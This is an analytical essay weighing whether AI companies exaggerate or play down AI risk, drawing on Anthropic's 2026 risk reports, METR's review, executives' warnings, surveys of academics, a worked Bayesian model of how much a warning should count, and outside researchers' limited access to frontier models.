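Some critics accuse AI companies of playing down danger to avoid regulation, lawsuits and bad publicity, while others accuse them of exaggerating it. Alexander (2026) rejects the second accusation in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and describes three versions of it. The first is that fear works as advertising, because software capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The second is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third is that fear persuades governments to let only a few large companies build AI, a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

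The two accusations lead to different predictions.

| Evidence | If companies play danger down | If companies play it up | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private documents | More worrying than public ones | Calmer than public ones | Anthropic's private estimate was slightly more worrying |
| Leaders' first warnings | Rare at any time | Begin once there is a product to sell | Altman warned of extinction before OpenAI existed |
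| Staff who leave | Become more outspoken | Lose interest in the danger | Hinton and Kokotajlo became more outspoken |
| University researchers | More worried than frontier company staff | Less worried than frontier company staff | Unknown, because the large surveys have no separate figures for frontier companies |

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 supports both accusations. Its public risk report in August was a little more reassuring than the private one. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A few weeks after the risk report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded more alarmed in public than almost anyone else in the industry. In *We Must Pace the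 Frontier* (2026), he called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up.

The timing of Amodei's warnings made people suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reports that Moreno, a US senator, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the sale. Alexander replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This is good evidence that he did not invent the fear to sell a product, but it doesn't rule out a commercial influence on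 when or how loudly he repeats it.

Alexander also argues that experts outside the large companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, most of whose 1,580 respondents were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Those answers are hard to explain as corporate advertising. But without separate answers from frontier company staff, the survey cannot establish whether academics are as worried as researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic.

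Executives have a much stronger financial motive for hype than ordinary researchers do. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and a researcher owns 0.001 per cent of it, or $5 million. If a frightening interview raised the company's value by 0.01 per cent, the researcher would gain $500, while an executive with 2 per cent would gain $1 million. The researcher could also lose a job and any shares not yet earned for giving that interview, so a researcher acting only out of self-interest would usually say nothing. Self-interest therefore doesn't explain well why some researchers warn of catastrophe under their own names.

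Regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because a sincere warning can still lead to a self-serving rule. White describes one of Amodei's later proposals as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Such a limit would first restrict the companies that already use AI heavily in their research, including Anthropic, but it could also preserve their lead. Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, which suggests they did not see it as a trick to help Anthropic alone. However, a rule that protected all three men's companies from newcomers would suit them too. A good way to judge the motive is to look at whom a proposed rule would restrict. A costly licence for every developer, for example, would hurt small companies most.

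Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence of its sincerity about risk than essays are. In November 2026, an MP asked ministers a question, recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that referred to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister's answer did not confirm or discuss the pause. A long delay would be difficult to explain as advertising, because it would cost the company revenue and give rivals time to catch up, but a delay of a week or two might attract enough attention to make up for the lost revenue.

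Company researchers can also be sincere but unrepresentative. Participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in AI's potential often leave universities for frontier companies. People who consider advanced AI a fantasy have little reason to take such a job, and those who think nobody should build it may refuse one. The people who do take these jobs tend to think AI is powerful and possibly dangerous but still worth building, and many of them presumably thought so before they were hired.

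Field and colleagues' few remarks about China suggest that working for a company does not by itself make researchers expect explosive progress. A Chinese professor told them that China's AI companies care about applications and making money, and that people there do not think an intelligence explosion is possible. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that Silicon Valley's culture may matter more than working for a company.

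The direction of bias matters because it changes how much a warning should count. Let *d* be a listener's initial estimate that a danger is real, *a* the chance that an employee would warn if it were real, and *b* the chance that the employee would warn if it were not. After hearing a warning, the listener should revise the estimate to

*d* × *a* / (*d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *b*)

The table uses invented values for *a* and *b* and an initial estimate of 10 per cent.

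| Employer | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourages warnings | 30% | 5% | 40% | 8% |
| Encourages warnings | 80% | 60% | 13% | 5% |

In this example, a warning is strong evidence if the speaker's employer discourages it, but it hardly changes the estimate if it suits the employer. Kokotajlo's warnings belong in the top row because he risked most of his wealth to be able to make them. A chief executive's warning shortly before a share sale is closer to the bottom row.

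### How free and well informed university researchers are

Outside researchers see the most advanced systems only when companies let them. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. In December a minister told UK Parliament that the government's AI Security Institute had strong relationships with Anthropic and other developers and continued to test the most capable models before release. Both statements can be true if companies decide case by case. A university professor has even less power than a government institute to insist on access.

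Lack of inside access seems to have misled some well-qualified outsiders. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected AI to be speeding up Anthropic's research substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher outside the large companies, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR eventually estimated a speed-up of about two times, which was closer to the figure of at least 1.5 that Anthropic had published six weeks before METR's assessment. However, METR used Anthropic's data, so its estimate was not a fully independent check.

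University researchers are not bound by company contracts, but they have careers to protect. A professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of academic culture, and that people who do not criticise seem to lack knowledge. A doctoral student said that anyone who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A frontier company researcher claimed that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding, but his account of universities deserves less weight than the academics' own accounts. Academics also have good reason to be sceptical, since AI researchers have promised too much for decades.

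These pressures make academics less likely to voice alarm, but academics can also benefit from expressing views that attract attention. A professor can become well known more easily by calling AI overhyped or predicting disaster than by saying that the evidence is mixed. Many university researchers also receive company money, which gives them some of the same reasons for caution as company employees.

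Nonprofits that study catastrophic risk have the opposite problem. Their donors usually give because they believe the danger is serious, and an organisation that decided it was small might lose its funding and its purpose. This does not make their findings wrong. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the company's July models was low, and then reported faster progress than METR's staff had expected. An organisation that only told donors what they wanted to hear would probably not have published the finding of low risk.

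Outsiders could correct companies better if they saw more of the evidence. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, at both companies and universities, favoured measures to increase transparency. The most common proposals were compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research and more information about the models they use only internally. Some of this information would help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for its redactions. A regulator or parliamentary committee could receive it in confidence and check a company's claims without publishing the details, but the public would then have to trust that body instead of the company.
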